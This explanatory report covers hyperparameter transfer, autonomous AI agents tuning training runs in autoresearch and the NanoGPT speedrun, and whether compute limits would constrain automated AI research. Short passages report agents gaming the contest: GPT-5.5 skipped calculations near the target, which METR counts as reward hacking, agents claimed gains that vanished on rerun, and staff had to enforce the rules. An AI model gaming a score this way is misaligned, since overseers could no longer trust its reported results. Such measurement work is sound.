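Zhou and colleagues also tested their formula against µP on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and the formula did better on both. After the final phase of training, the smaller model scored 43.5% on a general-knowledge test with the formula's learning rate and 42.2% with µP. The researchers suggest that a newer component, which keeps values inside the attention mechanism under control, had already fixed much of the instability that µP addresses. When they removed that component, the instability came back. They also found almost no benefit from tuning four groups of components separately, whereas Apple's finer-grained tuning had helped.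 Both teams worked with models far smaller than the largest current ones, so it is unclear which result would hold at that scale.

Other settings fail to transfer for simpler reasons. The right amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorising its data, depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size. Training length also matters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, with a fixed batch size, a run 100 times as long needs about a tenth of the learning rate. Transfer can also fail because the proxy is too small or trained too briefly. *Tensor Programs V* found that settings generally transferred only from models at least 256 numbers wide that had trained for at least 5,000 steps.

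Even settings that transfer may help less in a larger model. Apple's component-by-component tuning sped up training by a factor of 2.3 in the small model and 1.3 in the large one. Developers can look for such trends by running proxies at several sizes, which takes more compute than using one size but far less than a failed final run.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to tune

All these formulas and transfer rules come from pre-training or similar training on a fixed dataset. Researchers can measure success precisely there by averaging the prediction error over millions of tokens. In RL, the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks. A learning rate that is slightly too high at the start changes which attempts the model makes later, so a small difference between two runs can grow. RL also has more settings to choose, such as the number of attempts at each task and how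 strongly to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

Results are harder to tell apart as well. Suppose a model passes about half of its test tasks, and a researcher wants to detect a difference of two percentage points between two settings. At two standard errors, this takes about 5,000 test attempts for each setting:

2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2 / 5,000) = 0.02

That may be feasible for short mathematics problems, but not for tasks that take an agent hours. The researcher may also have to repeat each training run, since two runs with identical settings can produce different results.

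Small models are often poor stand-ins for large ones in RL. If a large model solves a task 20% of the time, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. A small model that solves it 0.5% of the time has only a 4% chance, so most groups of attempts would teach it nothing. A researcher can give the small model easier tasks, but the best settings for those may not suit hard ones. *Tensor Programs V* warns of a related problem, that its method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

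A search over RL settings may also favour those that help the model exploit a faulty reward. This risk is much lower in pre-training, where the score is the model's error in predicting text that was not in its training data.

### How far the compute claim holds

More programmers, human or AI, would barely speed up a standard search, so the claim is right on that point. Even someone with an excellent theory needs training runs to confirm it, especially for a new architecture or RL method. But the number of runs depends heavily on how well researchers choose them, and choosing them well takes statistics and mathematics more than coding. An AI that could derive a transfer rule for a new architecture might make hundreds of large trials unnecessary, while one that only wrote search scripts faster would save very little compute.

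Hyperparameter search may also be too small a part of pre-training to limit it much. If tuning uses 7% as much compute as pre-training, as in the GPT-3 experiment, eliminating it would reduce the total by only about 6.5%. The share could fall further as models grow, because the small model used for tuning can stay the same size. If compute does severely limit AI R&D, most of the demand probably comes from RL and from experiments with new ideas, where nobody yet has a reliable formula to copy.

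## What have AI agents achieved when they tune training on their own?

Choosing trials well saves compute, but it takes judgement as well as code. In 2026, several groups tested how much of that judgement AI agents have. Each gave an agent a small training program, some chips and a score to improve, then left it to plan and run its own experiments.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, popularised this kind of experiment in March with *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a training program with three main files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains plain-English instructions from the person in charge. The third holds the model's design, hyperparameters and training code, and the agent can rewrite any of it.

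The agent makes a change and trains the model for exactly five minutes. The program then measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, in bits per byte (lower is better). If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version. One chip can complete about 12 runs an hour, or about 100 overnight.

In Karpathy's own trial, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that these changes cut a larger model's training time by 11%. This is better evidence that the changes work than the small model's score, because changes that only helped by luck in five-minute runs probably wouldn't have helped the larger model.

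The individual changes were modest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) mentions adjusted constants in AdamW, an extra multiplier in the attention mechanism and even a different random seed, which can only help by luck. Karpathy said he had missed these improvements when tuning by hand, but did not claim they were novel research.

The agent also could not change the training data. In early March, people working on the same project had switched to a different dataset, which cut the time it took to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. That 27% cut was more than twice what the agent achieved in 700 experiments.

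Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that older methods could not write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments or look things up online. He conceded on Hacker News, though, that without more specific instructions the agent tends to do something like hyperparameter tuning.

### More chips, more runs

An agent with a single chip spends most of its time waiting for training runs to finish. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud services, estimates that the agent needs about a minute to plan and edit for each five-minute run, so it completes ten runs an hour. With no planning time, it would complete only 12 runs an hour.

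SkyPilot gave a Claude agent 16 chips for eight hours. The agent completed about 90 runs an hour, nine times as many as with one chip. It submitted about 910 experiments, and about 700 produced valid results. Using Claude cost about $9, and the chips cost about $260, or 97% of the total.

SkyPilot reported these figures from a demonstration of its own product. It says the 16 chips reached the best score nine times as fast as one chip would have, but it simulated the one-chip search instead of running it.

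More chips changed how the agent searched. With 16 chips, it could test a dozen combinations of settings at once and see how the settings affected one another, whereas with one chip it would have tested one change at a time. In one five-minute round, it tried six model widths, saw that wider models did better, and picked the best one.

But the gains shrank quickly. The first 200 or so experiments lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.981, and the next 500 lowered it only to 0.974. Some of the later improvement may have come from faster hardware. Three of the chips were a newer type that ran about 9% more training steps in five minutes, which lowered the score by about 0.005 with identical settings. At least one of the later best scores came from these chips.

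The agent noticed, without being told, that some chips were faster than others. It began screening ideas on the slower chips and retesting the best ones on the faster chips, where some settings that had won earlier lost. This is a small example of the transfer problem that affects all proxy runs.

Red Hat (2026), another software vendor, repeated autoresearch with 198 experiments and no human intervention. The agent kept 29 changes and lowered the model's error by 2.3%, similar to SkyPilot's 2.9%. Neither result shows how an agent compares with a skilled person, because no person tuned the same program with the same budget.

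### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a better comparison, because people have competed in it since May 2024. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its error on unseen web text falls to 3.28. They may change the model's design, its settings, the low-level code and the optimizer, which calculates each update. The record is the shortest training time.

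By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the speedrun time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Some of their ideas also work for much larger models. Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, has since helped train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two Chinese models.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found in 2025 that agents struggled to reproduce training-speed records that people had already set, even with detailed hints. By April 2026, the official history listed four new records that agents had helped set.

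In April, METR used an AI coding tool to help classify all 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderately original ideas accounted for a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves a further factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ideas. One of the less original ideas, switching to a newly released software library, sped up training by 30%. After the first 20 records, people relied more on their own inventions, which produced a third of the later records.

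All four of the agents' records used existing ideas, and METR rated none of them as deep. But four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people. If each had the same one-in-three chance of using a new invention as the later records overall, there would still be about a 20% chance that none of the four did:

(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20

A person shared the credit for each record, and METR could not tell how much guidance the agents had received or how many attempts had failed. But one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, which people had missed for months.

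### What the same money buys from people and agents

To get around these problems, METR ran its own agents and published the results in July. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person below that budget and less above it.

METR first estimated what improvements cost when people make them. Two of the most prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind each record. After METR scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' own, they came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

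It then tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each had up to $10,000 to spend on chips and model use over five days, with 32 H100s available throughout. The agents started from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds.

Identical training runs vary in speed and final error, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look better by luck. METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

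The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models than typical human contributions. His favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips. GPT-5.5 had found this opportunity by measuring how long training steps took.

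He rejected another of GPT-5.5's ideas, which was to skip some calculations once the model's error came within 0.001 of the target. That saved time in this contest but depended too much on the exact target to be useful elsewhere. METR considers such changes a form of reward hacking.

The horizons depend heavily on what human improvements cost, and two contributors' memories are thin evidence for that. METR recalculated them with lower and higher costs:

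| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Cheaper experiments would not have extended the horizons much. By METR's main estimate, matching Opus 4.8's full 1.5% gain with human labour would cost about $3,750, so its horizon could not have exceeded that without better ideas, even if the chips had been free.

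The contributors needed little computing power to set their records. One spent about $3,000 on chips for 18 records, or about $170 each, and one of the two told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". In most runs, the agents spent 70–90% of their budget on experiments. METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste by keeping so many chips available, but the difference is still large. On this task, agents seem to have used compute to make up for weaker judgement about what to try.

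### Newer models go further

METR's study did not include the strongest models of summer 2026. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, tested several of them on another track of the speedrun. This track scores entries by training steps instead of time and fixes the model's design, so contestants can change only the optimizer, the starting parameters and related settings. A method that needs fewer but slower steps could therefore win on this track without winning on METR's version.

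Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the company's first attempt, in May. Agents using Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, both fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

The agents relied heavily on people for those results. They could read other contestants' latest proposals online, and they needed new records set by people to keep improving. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to enforce the rules or redirect them. When the company accepted only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

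For its next study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access. The study covers 153 runs by 18 models, with eight H200 chips for each run. The agents started from a tuned version that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its version eight times and get an average error so low that luck alone would produce it only about once in a thousand tries.

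Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run. These are some of the results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of gap to human record closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
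| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

The best results are hard to compare because the runs differed in length. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs for each model and continued the best one if it looked promising after a day. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led after 24 hours, and Fable 5 had already beaten the result that took Opus 4.8 three days.

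Without internet access, GPT-5.5 did much worse than it had in May, when it could borrow from human contestants. It also had far less time and computing power than in May, so the lack of internet access explains only part of the difference.

No model found a fundamentally new method, and most found similar ideas. The stronger models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline runs with different random seeds before deciding, retested rejected ideas after changing other settings, and removed earlier improvements that had stopped helping. At one point Fable 5 tried pairing changes that hurt results individually but improved them together.

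Weaker models often rejected an idea after one bad run, even when their own mistakes had caused the failure. Grok 4.5 twice missed out on a useful method because of bugs in its code. Better checking, rather than faster coding, would have fixed this, and newer models were better at checking.

In both the METR and Prime Intellect studies, agents improved training without help, mainly by adjusting and combining known methods. Opus 4.8 sped up training by 1.5% in METR's study and needed 8.3% fewer steps in Prime Intellect's. These results look very different because the agents had different starting points. METR started them from a recent record, after people had already found most of the easy improvements, while Prime Intellect's agents could still save 690 steps by rediscovering known improvements.

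The agents could have recalled some of those rediscovered methods from their training. When METR started agents from a much older record, Opus 4.7 proposed applying "known speedrun improvements", so METR left those runs out of its results. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and a newer model's training data may cover more of the methods people have invented.

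Newer models are therefore clearly better at tuning, but it is less clear whether they can beat the best human work. Fable 5 finished 126 steps short of the human record. A better test would start it from the latest record, as METR did with older models, and measure how much it could improve on that record.

### Picking the low apples

Even if an agent can improve an algorithm for less money than a person, running it again may not double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain why with a model of people and robots picking apples, where each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach the whole tree, while the robots are cheaper but can reach only the lower branches.

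Let *λ* be the share of apples within the agents' reach, and let *x*_H and *x*_A be the amounts spent on people and agents. If *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples for each dollar, then the share of apples still on the tree is

*λ*e^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − *λ*)e^(−*r*_H*x*_H)

The first term counts low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second counts high apples, which only people can pick. Spending more on agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second.

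As an invented example, suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that people would pick 63% of the apples with $1 million (*r*_H = 1 per million dollars). With $220,000, agents would pick 44% and people would pick 20%. Doubling the agents' budget to $440,000 would raise their share only to 49%.

A developer should switch to people once the next dollar buys more from them than from agents. This happens when spending on agents reaches

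(1 / *r*_A) × ln[*λ*(*r*_A − *r*_H) / ((1 − *λ*)*r*_H)]

In the example, that is the $220,000 already spent. The expenditure horizon is higher, at about $690,000, because it compares everything the agents have picked with everything people would have picked for the same money. A developer who waited until the horizon to switch would waste most of the extra $470,000.

Under this model, a new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress. The agents make the improvements they can and then stall, while people continue to make progress at the same proportional rate as before. Better agents can make improvements that earlier ones couldn't, so the next generation brings another jump. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like steady growth.

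SkyPilot's agent made three-quarters of its gains in its first 200 or so experiments, and METR's agents made progress early and then slowed. On Prime Intellect's track, stronger models found improvements that weaker ones missed.

Progress did not always stall so sharply, though. METR found that the newer models it tested kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. In Prime Intellect's study, Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the following week or so, or about 37 a day.

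Cunningham and Shetty also leave some things out of their model that could change the outcome. A human discovery may open up new improvements for agents to find. For example, a new optimizer creates new settings to tune. People may also work faster with agents' help, and a shortage of compute might stop people or agents from testing their ideas.

They roughly estimated that in March 2026 agents could contribute about a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem. METR later measured a smaller contribution from Opus 4.8. Its speed-up was worth about 24 hours of human work, or three working days, at 16 hours for each 1% of speed-up.

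Rapid self-improvement is still possible under this model. If agents can find enough improvements to AI training, each generation could make the next one better by a larger amount, without people having to find the harder improvements. Whether that happens depends on how many easy improvements are left, and one small contest can't show that for all of AI R&D.

### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic found much larger gains in its own test, in which its models try to speed up the code for training a small language model. The best speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. According to Prime Intellect, the test uses ordinary processors, not the specialised chips on which developers train large models.

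The increase is good evidence that models got much better at optimizing code. But a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code takes at least 52 times as long to run as it needs to. Cunningham and Shetty describe a similar case on another benchmark, where an agent made a calculation 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python with calls to an existing library. Developers have already made most changes of this kind to the code for their largest models, where a 52-fold speed-up would be worth as much as 52 times as many chips.

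Research also includes many steps that faster training code doesn't shorten. Suppose running this code takes up 20% of a project's time, and the other 80% goes on choosing questions, building tests and interpreting results. By Amdahl's law, making the code 3 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1.15. Making it 52 times as fast raises that only to 1.24:

1 / (0.8 + 0.2/52) ≈ 1.24

Researchers could use the saved time to run more experiments, which might lead them to better ideas. How much this helps depends on whether they can think of experiments worth running, which Anthropic's test doesn't measure.

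### When there is no score to improve

Autoresearch, the speedrun and Anthropic's test all give the agent a goal that a program can measure. In open-ended research, the agent has to decide what to measure and whether the results answer the question.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

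Opus 4.8 had also found a real improvement to the speedrun in METR's study, so it could run useful experiments. But in the speedrun it could test a change within minutes and discard it if the score got worse, and it had no comparable way to tell when its answer to an open question was unconvincing.

Agents seem to have trouble coming up with new methods even when a program can measure which ones succeed, so the missing score may not be the whole explanation. Owen and Bye's agents had a measurable goal but still fell far short of the human technique. Prime Intellect's agents had a precise score when the company asked for new ideas, and none of those ideas worked.

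Two cases are too few to establish how often agents would fail at open-ended research, and authors may judge other answers to their own questions harshly. Even so, agents that can do the engineering let a researcher investigate several questions at once, though someone then has to read every result closely enough to reject the bad ones.

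## Would scarce compute hold back abundant AI researchers?

AI agents that plan their own experiments need chips to run those experiments. Hyperparameter tuning accounts for little of that demand, at least in pre-training, but researchers also need compute to test new model designs, training methods and datasets. A developer that suddenly had a million AI researchers might have no more chips for these tests than before.

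### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About 10% of this paid for the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, but also to generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released.

The estimate relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the rest of that year. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. Assuming three years instead would make little difference, lowering the final runs' share from about 10% to 8%. The cost of GPT-4.5 is less certain, because Epoch AI could only estimate that its training used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

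Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of training the models each company released:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
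| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share falls to about 12%, although that calculation still counts the research that went into those models.

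Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question. If they are right, knowledge can replace some experiments, as AI researchers would need it to if chips were scarce.

These shares also measure spending rather than calculations. Chips do fewer calculations per dollar in research than in a final run, because they sit idle between runs, when jobs fail and while people look for bugs. Agents that kept those chips busy would let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

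### Agents use chips too

In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its compute allocated to internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise be used for their experiments.

The 100-fold figure doesn't show how serious this competition is, because it doesn't give the starting share. If the share rose from 0.01% to 1%, it would hardly affect anyone's experiments, but if it rose from 0.2% to 20%, it would take a fifth of the chips.

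In October, half of OpenAI's researchers used at least $2,400 worth of agents a day, and a tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Even if the lower half used none, the average was at least $3,260 per researcher a day, or about $1.2 million a year. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would use roughly $1.2 billion worth a year, about 6% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The true cost is probably lower, since these figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers.

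That share may not stay small. Emberson measured use at the same prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If use kept doubling monthly, 6% of the research budget would become 96% in four months. Growth will have to slow unless agents get much cheaper to run or OpenAI gets far more chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

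More compute also makes it hard to tell what the agents have contributed. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that its supply of compute had also grown significantly. It expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

An episode that month suggests OpenAI's researchers already had more experiments to run than their chips could handle. New security rules cut the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models by 59.2% within a week. Researchers put other models on the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI didn't measure how useful those extra experiments were.

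### How much could unlimited labour achieve?

Economists describe trade-offs between inputs with a production function, a formula for how much a given mix of them yields. Let *L* be research labour, whether from people or AI, let *E* be experiment compute, and let *R* be the resulting pace of research:

*R* = (*aL*^*p* + (1 − *a*)*E*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

*a*, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much weight labour gets, and *p* sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists usually express this ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − *p*). Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case adding more of one helps less and less unless the other grows too.

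Set labour and compute to 1 at the start, with *a* = 0.5, so that the pace of research is also 1. Then let labour grow without limit while compute stays fixed. If *p* is negative, *L*^*p* shrinks towards zero, which leaves

highest possible *R* = 0.5^(1/*p*)

With *p* = −1, research can never go more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers join and however clever they are. With *p* = −0.25, the ceiling is 16 times. If *p* is zero or more, there is no ceiling. (At exactly zero, the formula turns into the square root of *L* × *E*, so 100 times the labour makes research 10 times as fast.)

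| *p* | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

The rows differ little at ten times the labour, so we could learn little from the early effects of automation about where progress might stop. The ceiling also depends on *a*, which nobody knows either. With *p* = −0.25, it drops from 16 times to about 3 times if *a* is 0.25, and rises to 256 times if *a* is 0.75.

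The table assumes that extra labour takes no compute away from experiments. Suppose a developer moves a fifth of its research chips to agents, which multiplies labour by 10 but cuts experiment compute to 0.8 of its original level. With *p* = −1, research goes 1.5 times as fast, compared with 1.8 if the agents had needed no chips. Moving half the chips would multiply labour by 25, but research would be slightly slower than with no agents. With *p* = 0, the same move would make research 3.5 times as fast. The best split of chips between agents and experiments therefore depends heavily on the elasticity.

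### What developers' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what developers had bought. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, developers should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

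If developers choose the cheapest mix of labour and compute, the research function implies that

log(compute / staff) = elasticity × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a developer would use four times as much compute per employee with an elasticity of 2, but about 1.4 times as much with an elasticity of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour at 2.58. Taken at face value, this means abundant AI labour could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

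They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to full size that a developer could run, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. As models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Each calculation got cheaper over the decade, but models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding full-size experiments achieves nothing.

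Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | Elasticity using raw compute | Elasticity using full-size experiments |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimate is less certain than that suggests. The figure for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. The 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though with *a* = 0.5 the ceiling would be very high, at around 300 times the starting pace.

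The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Developers don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of the compute used to train a developer's models. They based this ratio on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Wu's later work with Denain suggests that everything besides the final training runs takes three to nine times as much compute as those runs. Using the wrong ratio would bias the study's estimates only if the true ratio changed over time.

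The assumption is a bigger problem for the version with full-size experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments a developer can run never changes. Without that variation in the data, the estimate of how well labour can replace these experiments rests on an assumption instead of evidence. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong for that reason.

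The headcount and wage data were also rough, since headcounts included staff who did no research and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites. Developers also added compute faster than staff during this period, whereas automation would add researchers faster than compute. A company that learned to use more chips per person may not be able to use a thousand AI researchers per chip.

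### Smaller, fewer and cheaper experiments

Epoch AI had earlier suggested using evidence from other industries. One study of US manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a *p* of about −0.4 and a ceiling of just under 6 times. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an April 2025 research note, argues that AI research is much less constrained than this.

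Forethought argues, in part, that estimates of how easily labour can substitute for capital in the wider economy are a poor guide to AI research. These estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automating research could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and think faster as well as more numerous. And substitution tends to be easier over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Forethought expects fast-thinking AI researchers to reorganise in days or weeks, but it has no evidence on this.

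The more important argument is that researchers could learn more from the same chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, design experiments that answer several questions, and stop runs as soon as the result is clear. Some improvements, such as better software around an existing model, need few large experiments. Forethought argues that research need not stall when one approach runs short of compute, because researchers can switch to whichever approach needs the least.

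Better algorithms should also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, a developer can train twice as many models to that level on the same chips. This would help less if researchers needed to experiment on models near the frontier, which keep getting larger. Forethought argues that such experiments aren't essential. It says that the number the world had enough compute to run fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, but algorithmic progress didn't slow.

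*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for that steady progress. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute training then took. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than half. Together, the ones they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

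They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as training gets larger. One was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, all the improvements they examined combine to a factor of 3,360. These two changes contribute factors of about 352 and 3.7, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

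If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from applying a few old ones with more and more compute. Algorithmic progress could have continued while full-size experiments became scarcer, because larger training runs made the transformer more and more valuable. That source of progress would disappear with a fixed supply of chips, which considerably weakens Forethought's historical argument.

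It also weakens the claim that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments. A method that cuts compute by a factor of 300 in the largest runs may cut it by a factor of only 10 in the small runs researchers use to test ideas, so they would gain far fewer extra experiments than a 300-fold saving would allow.

But the study also shows how informative small experiments can be. Its transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and training them at several sizes was enough to reveal that their advantage over LSTMs grew with scale. A researcher who compared the two at only one size would have missed this. Most of the other changes had about the same effect at every size tested, so testing them at one small size might have been enough to judge them.

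Small experiments have also misled the field. Influential research from 2020 advised developers to put too much compute into larger models and too little into more data, and the balance later had to be corrected. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the errors arose partly because the experiments were too small and left out some of the models' parameters. Researchers who understood the problem better could have avoided some of these errors without more chips.

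Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, from models with under 30 million parameters to the frontier of 2023. They also studied pre-training and mostly left out improvements in data, because they considered existing estimates too uncertain. Their results provide little evidence about RL, where researchers are now looking for many improvements.

Forethought settles on a *p* between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it finds it implausible that the speed-up from unlimited superintelligent researchers would have a ceiling below tenfold. This is an intuition about what such researchers could do, so someone who thinks most ideas need large tests has little reason to share it.

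According to the formula, 1,000 times the labour makes research 32 times as fast if *p* is 0 but only about 10 times as fast if *p* is −0.2. Tenfold is still a large acceleration, but the gap conflicts with Forethought's claim that values of *p* in its range make little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

Overall, Forethought put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. It defined this as software improvements made in under a year, without more hardware, that are equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

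### What researchers expect

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five AI researchers about how much automation could speed up AI progress, and their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times. If those estimates were ceilings, they would correspond to *p* between about −1 and −0.23 with *a* = 0.5. Five guesses are weak evidence, and their wide range suggests that working in the field isn't enough to answer the question.

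Agents have since taken over much of the coding and debugging that occupied Owen's eight interviewees in 2024, so researchers may run into compute limits they seldom reached before.

Forethought cites a survey on the value of talent, in which the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if all of a developer's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is even roughly right, researchers with better judgement could make much faster progress with the same chips.

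Agents may not have this judgement yet. In OpenAI's interviews in November 2026, researchers said agents still lacked "research taste" and people had to check their work closely before running it at a larger scale, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But in pre-training, one researcher said an idea for GPT-6.2 Astra had started working well only after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, suggested a change. A suggestion like that might prevent many failed runs.

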